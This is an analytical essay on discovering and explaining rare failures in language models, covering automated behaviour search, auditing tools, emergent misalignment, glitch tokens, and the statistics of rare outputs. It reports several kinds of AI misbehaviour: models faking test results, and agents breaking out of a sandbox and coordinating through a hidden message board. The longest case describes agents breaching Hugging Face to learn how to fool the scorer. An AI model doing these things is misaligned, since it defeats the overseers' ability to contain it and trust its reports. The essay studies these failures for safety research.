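Such a search produces more answers than anyone can read, so WeirdChat uses Gemma 4 31B as the judge model. The judge follows a rubric, which is a series of yes-or-no questions used to decide whether a behaviour is present. For example, a rubric for detecting false claims of having run code might include whether the answer claims that the model ran the code and whether the model had any means of running it.

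Chowdhury and colleagues' first judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation. This mistake would hardly matter in an ordinary test, because few answers mention ice. But a search keeps whatever the judge accepts and then looks for similar prompts, so it finds more ways to get advice about ice. If a model encourages self-harm in one answer in a million and recommends ice in one in 10,000, there are 100 false alarms for every real case, and this ratio grows as the real behaviour gets rarer.

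A random sample of answers would probably not reveal the fault, since it might contain no advice about ice. Chowdhury and colleagues instead had a person review transcripts that the search had found using a draft rubric. Whenever the person and the judge disagreed, a language model revised the rubric to match the person's labels. They repeated this until the judge's labels consistently matched the person's.

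This procedure is sensible, but it is better at catching false alarms than missed cases. A person who reviews only what the search found won't see the bad answers that the draft rubric excluded. These can be hard to classify. One answer from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged suicide and then gave the number of a crisis line. A rubric that classed any answer with such a number as safe would have missed it. Gemma 4 31B is also one of the six models under study, and it may be poor at detecting faults that it shares.

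### Clustering, rates and ranking

Once they had the transcripts, Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into patterns, then sampled many new answers from the model to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Without these estimates, a reader couldn't distinguish a prompt that triggers a behaviour every time from one that triggered it once by chance.

Finally, a language model ranked the patterns by how surprising or potentially dangerous they were. Each received an Elo score, a rating used in chess to turn the results of many games into a single scale. The ranking helps a reader decide where to start among 1,300 patterns, but it combines surprise with danger, so a developer deciding what to fix first would need a separate ranking by danger.

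### Checking the search by another method

For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the search found prompts that made the model claim to have run code when it hadn't. It found none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. The model may never do these things, or the search may not have been good enough.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked this without looking for prompts. They trained the model on blatant examples of each behaviour, but let the training change only a small random share of the adjustable parameters. They reasoned that a model should learn a behaviour more easily under this restriction if it already has the tendency. With 5% of the parameters, the model's score for false claims about code reached 64% of its score when training could change all of them, compared with 0% for anger and hard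 drugs.

The result matches the search in all three cases, which is encouraging, but three behaviours in one model are a small test. Kane and colleagues knew the search results when they chose the behaviours, and they have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Bloom and Petri

Bloom and Petri are tools for testing a model through simulated conversations. Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures a behaviour that a researcher has already chosen. The researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, optionally, some example transcripts. One language model analyses the description, generates scenarios that might produce the behaviour, and simulates the user and any tools. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share that score at least 7.

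Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, such as going along with a user's delusions and resisting shutdown. They ran 300 conversations for each model and behaviour. To check the scores, they also gave models ten different quirks through hidden instructions and compared each with the same model without the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

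Gupta and colleagues' best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed well with human scores on 40 transcripts (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). But the results also depend on which model plays the user. For a quirk that made a model increasingly peppy during a conversation, most of the models tried as the user produced a gap of about six points between the altered and ordinary versions, while GPT-5 produced a gap of one point. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the model playing the user was bad at drawing out the behaviour.

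With Petri, the researcher specifies less in advance. They describe a scenario, and an automated auditor explores how the model behaves in it. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or write the beginning of the model's reply. People then read the transcripts, which may show behaviour that nobody asked about. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is.

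Automated investigators can also settle on a theory too early, and Bacon's complaint about people who defend their first principle seems to apply to them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the source of Bloom's ten quirks, describes an agent whose task was to uncover a hidden goal researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded only 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it kept to its first hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

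### Amplifying what training changed

Someone who has just trained a model further may want to know what else the training changed, without having a particular behaviour in mind. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a method for this. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The method compares the logits before and after training and exaggerates the difference:

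amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

The number α sets the amount of exaggeration. If training made a token ten times as likely and α is 1, amplification makes it roughly another ten times as likely. The program picks a token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

| Experiment | α | Bad answers with ordinary sampling | Bad answers with amplification |
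|---|---|---|---|
| Llama model trained on data with 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo model after 5% of a training run | 20 | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Model with a planted trigger, tested without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The OLMo experiment is the most impressive. The model had always refused one harmful request before the training run, and complied once in 100 answers after it. Amplification showed the change when training was only 5% complete, early enough for a developer to stop and investigate. The model with a planted trigger was an easier target, because it occasionally produced its secret phrase without the trigger. Goodfire acknowledges that a model with a perfectly planted trigger would never do this.

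Amplification requires the logits of both versions, and somebody still has to choose prompts and recognise a bad answer. It is also little help in finding faults that both versions share. If a model answered lifeboat questions in Russian as often before the training as after it, there would be no difference to amplify. Developers who build on an open model could use WeirdChat to look for faults they may have inherited and amplification to look for faults they have added.

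Goodfire warns that the method detects behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are. The amplified answers may also differ from the model's natural mistakes. Xun and colleagues collected 50 million natural answers from a small Qwen model to each of 20 ordinary prompts, then tested ways other than amplification to make it misbehave more often. Asked what "get sandbagged" means, the model naturally swore about once in 18,000 answers, and in the examples they print, the swear word appears in an otherwise ordinary definition. Adding an instruction made swearing common but produced unrelated abuse, and altering the model's internal activity produced gibberish. Goodfire's printed examples of amplified answers are mostly coherent, but researchers should compare them with natural failures before drawing conclusions about causes.

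WeirdChat mostly avoids this problem because its rates come from the unaltered model. Its prompts are artificial, however, and some may be ones that no user would ever send.

### Failures that nobody thought to describe

These searches rely on some theory. Someone has to decide that false claims to have a body are worth looking for and write a rubric for them, and the search will then reject answers that are strange in other ways. The format of the search also reflects a theory about where failures occur. Kane and colleagues studied the emotional distress that Gemma3-27b expresses, which becomes apparent only after several exchanges. A search limited to single messages would miss it however long it ran.

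A search for a broad category of failure can still return surprises. Chowdhury and colleagues searched for inappropriate behaviour and found that Inkling made a sexual advance to someone who asked how to clean grout. A tester would be unlikely to think of asking about grout. The researchers decided in advance what counted as a failure, but they learned from the search what triggers it, and the trigger is what needs explaining.

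*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a search for extreme responses. The prompts were short strings of characters from mixed scripts, with no clear request. The models identified the text as unreadable and often wrote that they should stop or ask for clarification, but they carried on anyway. Some invented a task, and others repeated one piece of text until they reached the length limit. It would have been difficult to write a rubric for this behaviour in advance.

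A slightly wrong target can also be useful, so an auditor may need only a rough idea of what is wrong. Kane and colleagues chose seven models because they clearly showed their planted behaviours, then trained them on examples of related but not identical behaviours. One model had been made sceptical of AI laws, and its examples argued for releasing advanced models quickly and dismissed safety checks. With 10–20% of the parameters, the altered models picked up the related behaviours clearly more readily than the original did.

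These replies work better for unexpected triggers than for unexpected kinds of failure. The Russian answer would be a good test of this because it doesn't obviously belong to any of the kinds of behaviour that Chowdhury and colleagues list. It is evidence that a broad search can find failures nobody had described if it turned up during a search for something else, but not if someone had already written a rubric for switching languages.

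Subtle failures, such as slightly worse tax advice, are a greater worry because a search for striking transcripts will probably miss them, as news reports do. Reading a random sample of the answers that every rubric rejected would be an easy precaution against missing visible failures that nobody has described. If 1% of those answers contained such a failure, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reader would still have to recognise it.

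### Why the number of patterns is not a failure rate

WeirdChat's catalogue of 1,300 patterns doesn't show how often users meet these behaviours, because the prompts that trigger them may be rare. Suppose one pattern appears in 90% of answers to a prompt that makes up one in 100 million messages, and another appears in 1% of answers to a prompt that makes up one in 1,000. Users would meet the second pattern about 1,100 times as often, although the first looks much worse in the catalogue. WeirdChat supplies rates like the 90% and the 1%, but the frequency of each prompt would have to come from a reference distribution, such as a sample of real conversations.

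The number of failures found also depends on how thoroughly people search. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety-test prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B. With five answers per prompt, 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, 1,554 did, about twice as many. The share of all answers that were unsafe barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, so the higher count of failing prompts does not show that the model had become more dangerous.

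The total number of patterns also depends on the clustering. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped prompts, so one behaviour with many different triggers can produce many patterns. Finer groups would raise the total even with the same transcripts.

Failure rates are more meaningful when someone applies a rubric to prompts the search did not choose. Xun and colleagues applied two of WeirdChat's rubrics to answers to an ordinary question about how to excel in life without being genetically gifted. The Qwen model encouraged suicide in about one answer in 4,500 and falsely claimed to have a body in about one in 1,200. These figures cover only one question and one very small model, but they show how often that model failed on a question a real user had asked.

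### What a reproducible prompt adds

A news report about a chatbot usually describes one conversation that nobody else can repeat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, notes in its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that missing details also make incidents harder to grade. The founder of the community list *Rare LLM behaviours* wanted to turn the list into an evaluation so that others could reproduce its entries, but did not have time.

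Each WeirdChat entry includes the prompt and the name of a model that anyone can download. Chowdhury and colleagues got the Inkling answer they quote by running the catalogue's grout prompt separately, so that answer is not in the catalogue. A sceptic can also run the prompt, and can remove the mention of being on hands and knees to see whether the advance still occurs. Within four months, Kane and colleagues had used WeirdChat's findings to test a new auditing method, and Xun and colleagues had used its rubrics to compare ways of sampling rare behaviour, neither of which would have been possible with a screenshot.

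Unlike a provoked transcript, a news report can show that a real person encountered a failure and what harm followed. METR's list excludes evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour, while WeirdChat consists entirely of them. To check whether a reported failure is still possible, someone could write a rubric from the report and search for prompts that reproduce the failure in current models.

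## From single AI failures to explanations

A reproducible failure still needs an explanation. In medicine, Venning checked how many of 47 anecdotes from one year had held up. Nobody seems to have done this for AI anomalies, so the available evidence is a handful of well-known cases. In the best of them, an odd observation led to an explanation that also worked on previously unexamined models. In others, the explanation came before the cases or was wrong.

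### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins published posts about strings of text, most famously "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made OpenAI's GPT models behave strangely. They had been grouping tokens by their internal representations and searching for inputs that would produce a chosen output, but they had no theory about these particular tokens.

The explanation that soon emerged concerns the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers usually build one by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair in a sample of text. A string that is common in the sample becomes a single token. The developers then train the model, often on different text. If a username appeared thousands of times in the sample but hardly ever in the training text, the model has a token for the name but has learned almost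 nothing about it.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this explanation to search for rarely seen tokens without a list of strange replies. A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Many models keep separate vectors for reading a token and for producing it. In these models, the reading vector changes only when the token appears in the training text, apart from a routine adjustment in some models that shrinks it towards zero. An unusually short reading vector therefore suggests that the model has rarely seen the token.

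Other models use the same vector for both purposes, and length is then a less reliable sign. But training pushes the vectors of all tokens that are never the right answer in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of tokens they knew to be unused, which gives a reference vector u, and compared every other token's vector e with it:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| × |u|)

A distance near zero means that the token's vector points the same way as those of the unused tokens. For each model, Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to produce the token if it were ordinary. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

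They could check the explanation directly on OLMo, a model whose training data are public. Their measures closely tracked how often each token appeared in the data. When they tried the prompts on all 49,575 tokens, 191 failed. Of those, 175 were on the shortlist of 993, compared with about four expected on a random shortlist of that size.

The most convincing evidence comes from models that share a tokeniser but not their training data.

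| Model | Origin of its tokeniser | Confirmed among tokens tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

The two models that use another model's tokeniser have far more under-trained tokens than that model does. SolidGoldMagikarp is on the list of confirmed under-trained tokens for GPT-J but not for GPT-2, although both models use the same token for it, so the string alone can't explain the fault.

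A mismatch between tokeniser and training data is only part of the explanation. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 tokens in Gemma 2B but only 800 in the larger Gemma 7B, out of the same number tested. The theory also predicts which tokens will fail, but not what the model will write instead. Still, it worked on two dozen models, most of them unrelated to the original posts. Land and Bartolo also reported a related fault, some special tokens that ordinary text could never produce, and Google's Gemma team then fixed it.

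The discovery of these odd tokens is probably AI's best example of an anomaly that came before its explanation, but it isn't evidence for large catalogues. A few dozen tokens were enough to suggest the cause, and people could then find the rest without collecting more strange replies.

### A list that illustrated an existing idea

In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and scored well without finishing the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

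Victoria Krakovna has maintained a master list of specification gaming cases since 2018. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, explains that the examples had been scattered across several lists. It limits the new list to behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. The post already attributes this behaviour to badly specified objectives, and researchers had by then been writing for some years about agents that exploit their reward, so the list illustrated a theory that already existed.

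The list still has some value as evidence because it includes both agents that learn by trial and error and programs that evolve through mutation and selection. These methods have so little in common that the shared fault probably lies in the objectives rather than in one way of learning. The examples are also memorable, which helps when explaining the problem to people outside the field.

But the list can't show which flawed objectives an agent will exploit. Its entries differ in task, agent and objective all at once, and it omits every case in which an agent with an equally flawed objective did what its designers wanted. Someone who wanted a more detailed theory would have to keep the task the same and change one thing at a time. The inclusion rule also makes surprises less likely, because contributors have to recognise an example as specification gaming before they submit it.

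### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, in which training on a narrow fault produces broad misbehaviour, is called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the original rate as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o, and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

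Because the anomaly came from an experiment rather than a catalogue of complaints, other researchers could repeat it and change one factor at a time. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They asked models 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Their experiments bear on several simple explanations for the anomaly.

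| Possible cause | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something peculiar to code | Train on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance | Broad misalignment |
| Fine-tuning of any kind | Train on correct answers instead | No broad misalignment |
| Damage to the model's safety training | Start from a version that never had any | Much the same misalignment |
| Copying the style of detailed bad answers | Let the model write its own answers and reward the wrong ones | Misalignment in many of the fields tried |

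A model trained only on bad advice about cars, for instance, suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the training had strengthened a character the model could already play. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity had grown most. Then they tried steering the model with each feature by adding it to the model's internal activity.

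Ten features had the strongest effects. The researchers called one of them the "toxic persona". Adding it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the misbehaviour. Some reasoning models given similar training mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Anyone who tries 1,000 features is likely to find some that make a model behave badly, so the effect of adding the toxic persona is rather weak evidence about what the fine-tuning did. The effect of subtracting it is better evidence, because subtraction worked on models trained on different kinds of wrong answer. The feature's activity also distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, and sometimes rose before a model's answers showed anything wrong. Training on 200 examples of good code was enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

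Later work has supported part of this explanation and complicated the rest. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

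When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents about villains, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did make them misaligned. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar, since human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. Perhaps a model has to be trained to give bad answers as an assistant, and training on text about bad characters is not enough. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by fine-tuning models on the same villain stories rewritten in several formats.

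Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions elicit much more of the misbehaviour than others. They could partly predict this pattern from a model's internal activity before the narrow training, so some of the pattern was already there. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that the breadth of the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. It also describes earlier work in which blocking certain internal directions during training on insecure code cut the resulting misalignment about tenfold in one Qwen model.

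A newer paper, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), suggests that the toxic persona is only part of the explanation, and that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages the model's ability to play different characters. In its experiments, models answered a moral questionnaire in various roles before and after training on insecure code, with models trained on secure code as a comparison. If the proposal is right, subtracting one feature should reduce the malice without restoring the lost range of characters.

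By August 2026, the persona account therefore described well what changes inside a misaligned model and was a useful guide to reversing the change. It was much less settled why one kind of training causes the change and another does not.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well an agent can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

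On 21 July OpenAI (2026) gave the first public explanation, that its models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and called them "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Fortune (2026) repeated this explanation eight days later. It was a sensible first guess, since agents often cheat on tests and the answers are the most obvious thing for them to seek.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the models write out as they work. To pass a task, an agent has to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke into the target. The records showed that within hours of the first messages, and more than two days before the attack, agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task.

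The agents didn't trust this shortcut. The instructions allowed only one way of getting the flag, and the agents had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that cheated. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. METR judged that this was their main aim and that stealing answers was secondary. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by just submitting the flag.

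The difference matters for prevention. If the agents had been looking only for answers, blocking access to solutions might have been enough. If they were trying to understand the scorer, a company would do better to remove impossible tasks, or perhaps to tell agents exactly how it will mark their work.

METR's evidence about motive is weaker than its headline suggests. An AI model labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and METR did not check the labels in detail. Of the 100, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 showed both. When the labelling model had to pick one primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR adds that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want a transcript for what it revealed about the scorer.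 A model's written reasoning may also not fully reflect what causes its actions.

So the first explanation was more incomplete than false. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The two reports could both be right about different agents. The term "specification gaming" doesn't help to choose between them, because it covers both stealing an answer and tricking the scorer.

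Researchers could settle the question better with an experiment than with more reading. They could tell half the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If an agent's main goal was to fool the scorer, it should then stop trying to break in anywhere, because it already had the flag. But METR could not run the internal research model that had powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Deactivating the model was understandable for safety, but it made the model's behaviour much harder to explain.

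The conditions that led agents to the message board are clearer than their motives. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and many of these were probably impossible. These tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to take part.

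OpenAI calls the incident the product of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its review of the training suggests the contributing factors were less rare than their combination. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May, and training had sometimes rewarded them for getting round the limits of their environment. In AISI's tests the same month, agents built on another company's model also picked up messages left by an earlier agent. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results.

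People at OpenAI had also seen parts of the pattern beforehand. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. A month later, staff found a similar board after a security alert and decided that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. These cases fit Macrae's complaint about collecting reports without investigating them, though the signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time.

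Since the incident, OpenAI has built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary results, the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This suggests that the instructions and software strongly affect the model's behaviour, though it doesn't show which part made the difference.

### The tank that nobody can find

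Some of the best-known anomalies in AI are of doubtful origin. In the most popular story, the American army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. The network seems to work perfectly, but then someone notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so it has learned to recognise the weather.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions of this story. In some, the network separates tanks from empty forest. In others, it separates American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. The clue it picks up on also changes, from the clouds to the angle of the shadows, the trees or the way a laboratory developed the film. Nobody has found an original report. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a 1992 version that already calls the story a "legend".

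The story probably began at a conference in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speculative question about early research on recognising tanks. The researchers had chosen their photographs in a way that avoided the problem he raised. Over decades of retelling, his question seems to have turned into a report of an actual failure.

The danger in the story is real, since networks do exploit accidental patterns in their training data, and that is probably why so few people asked for a source. But nobody can learn anything new from it, because there are no photographs to re-examine and no network to test on pictures of a cloudy day without tanks.

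In a newer story, a network that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs looked for snow in the background instead. People retell this as an accident that embarrassed its makers, but Ribeiro and colleagues, who described the network in 2016, wrote that they had trained it badly on purpose. They wanted to know whether people would notice the fault when they saw which parts of a picture the network relied on, and most did. The network is good evidence about the value of such explanations, but not about how often this fault happens by accident.

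### What made some cases productive

Without the records from the Hugging Face case, outsiders would have only OpenAI's first announcement and would still think that the agents had wanted nothing but answers. Most transcripts had small gaps, however, and about 7% of the agents had falsified some entries while practising how to fool the scorer. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records, and noticed that the model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Someone with the raw transcripts could repeat the reading with a different model.

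Reproduction matters even more when the explanation is contested. Vetter and colleagues could challenge one version of the persona account because they could fine-tune public models themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with the research model that led the intrusion. Researchers could partly make up for this by giving public models impossible tasks and a shared place to leave notes. If the models cooperated in the same way, that would support OpenAI's account of the conditions, although they might fail to cooperate only because they were less capable.

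The way people select records can easily exclude contrast cases. METR first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that stayed out of the attack were likely to be missing. It later received 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack. Only then could METR calculate that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. For the same reason, the correct answers in the experiments on emergent misalignment were as informative as the wrong ones.

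Making a prediction about new models is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Land and Bartolo's idea met it most fully, because it specified which tokens would fail before anyone prompted the model. The persona account has made successful predictions about reversing misalignment, but it did not predict that stories about villains would have so little effect. The list of specification-gaming examples makes no prediction precise enough to be proved wrong.

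Like thalidomide, however, glitch tokens and emergent misalignment are famous because they led to useful findings, so they are a biased sample. Someone could use Venning's method to estimate more fairly how often studying an anomaly produces such findings. WeirdChat is a good starting point because its release has a fixed date and anyone can rerun its prompts. Someone could pick 50 of its patterns at random now and check in two years how many have an explanation that correctly predicted failures in other models. If five did, the share for the whole catalogue would probably lie between 3% and 22%. That range is wide, but the sample would include patterns that led to no useful findings, perhaps including the Russian answer about the lifeboat.

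## How many samples it takes to see a rare output

People can't explain a failure until someone has seen it, and whether testers see a rare one depends largely on how many answers they sample. The number they need is easy to calculate, but it is often more than a developer can feasibly sample.

### Repeated use

If each use of a model fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, all n of them succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives:

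chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The expected number of failures is a different quantity, n × p. With p at one in a million, the two compare as follows.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of harmful outputs and the chance of at least one are nearly equal when both are small, so they are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues confuse them in a footnote about a model that answers a million queries a day and fails once in a million. They correctly say that it would produce one harmful output a day on average, but they treat the chance of at least one as approximately 1. There would be no harmful output on about 37% of days, and two or more on about 26%. A developer who watches a million uses and sees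 no failures therefore can't conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million.

Whether failures are independent affects the chance of seeing at least one, but not the expected number. Suppose failures come in bursts of 100 and still average one per million uses. A burst then happens about once in 100 million uses, so a million uses have only about a 1% chance of containing any failure. Bursts are realistic for agents. In AISI's tests, later agents reused the accounts and files that an earlier one left behind.

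### The rule of three

Testers usually face the reverse problem. They have run n tests without a failure and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the rule's history in medicine, including a 1983 discussion in which Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

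After 3,000 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the result is compatible with 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean tests. A model with a failure rate above the limit would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what people knew about the model beforehand.

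*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that passes all 520 could still fail on up to about one in 174 prompts (0.57%). If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, it would pass the whole set 59% of the time.

Kaur also argues against dismissing such tests. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. The evidence is weaker for rarer failures. Kaur calculates that a clean result is about 14 times as likely from a model with a 0.5% failure rate as from one with a 1% rate, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to tell the last two models apart.

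### What counts as one test

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that their inputs come from the same reference distribution as inputs in actual use. Test sets often violate the first assumption because many of their prompts come from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts count as about 1,580 independent prompts, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation.

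Sampling several answers to each prompt creates a similar problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, described 328 prompts with five answers each and counted four prompts as failures. Kaur points out that readers can calculate what share of the prompts failed but not what share of the 1,640 answers failed, even though users receive individual answers.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds more of these difficulties in the zero and near-zero results that developers report. OpenAI's example came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and Google allowed five to 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can simply replace n in the rule of three. A reported rate of 0% without a denominator may not mean there were no failures, since four failures in 1,000 tests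 also round to 0%.

In red teaming, each attempt usually builds on the last, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one test, even if it involves a hundred prompts. A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is safe if the team nearly always breaks unsafe models and seldom breaks safe ones. Suppose a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. It is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. If it succeeds against 85% of safe models instead, it is only 1.5 times as likely. Developers could measure a team's success rate against unsafe models by testing it on a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur says they almost never report this rate.

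The assumption about inputs is harder to satisfy. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users. By two measures, the test prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This is unsurprising because the sets were designed to provoke harm, and they may well resemble real attacks. But finding no failures on such a set limits the failure rate only for prompts like those in it. Estimating the rate in real use requires separate evidence.

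### Ten thousand answers to one request

A test can also miss a failure because it takes too few answers to each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and found that a single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. It recommends at least three answers per prompt. Three may be enough to show what a model usually does, but if a prompt gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, even 20 answers will almost certainly all be harmless.

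Angell and colleagues gave five small models with public weights 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. For each request they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and 10,000 answers drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. A judge model scored all the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
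|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also changed with the number of answers per request. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 answers per request it had done so for more. This can happen if one model has more requests that it answers harmfully fairly often and the other has more that it answers harmfully very rarely. A tester who stops at ten answers and one who continues to 10,000 could therefore recommend different models, even if both read their results correctly.

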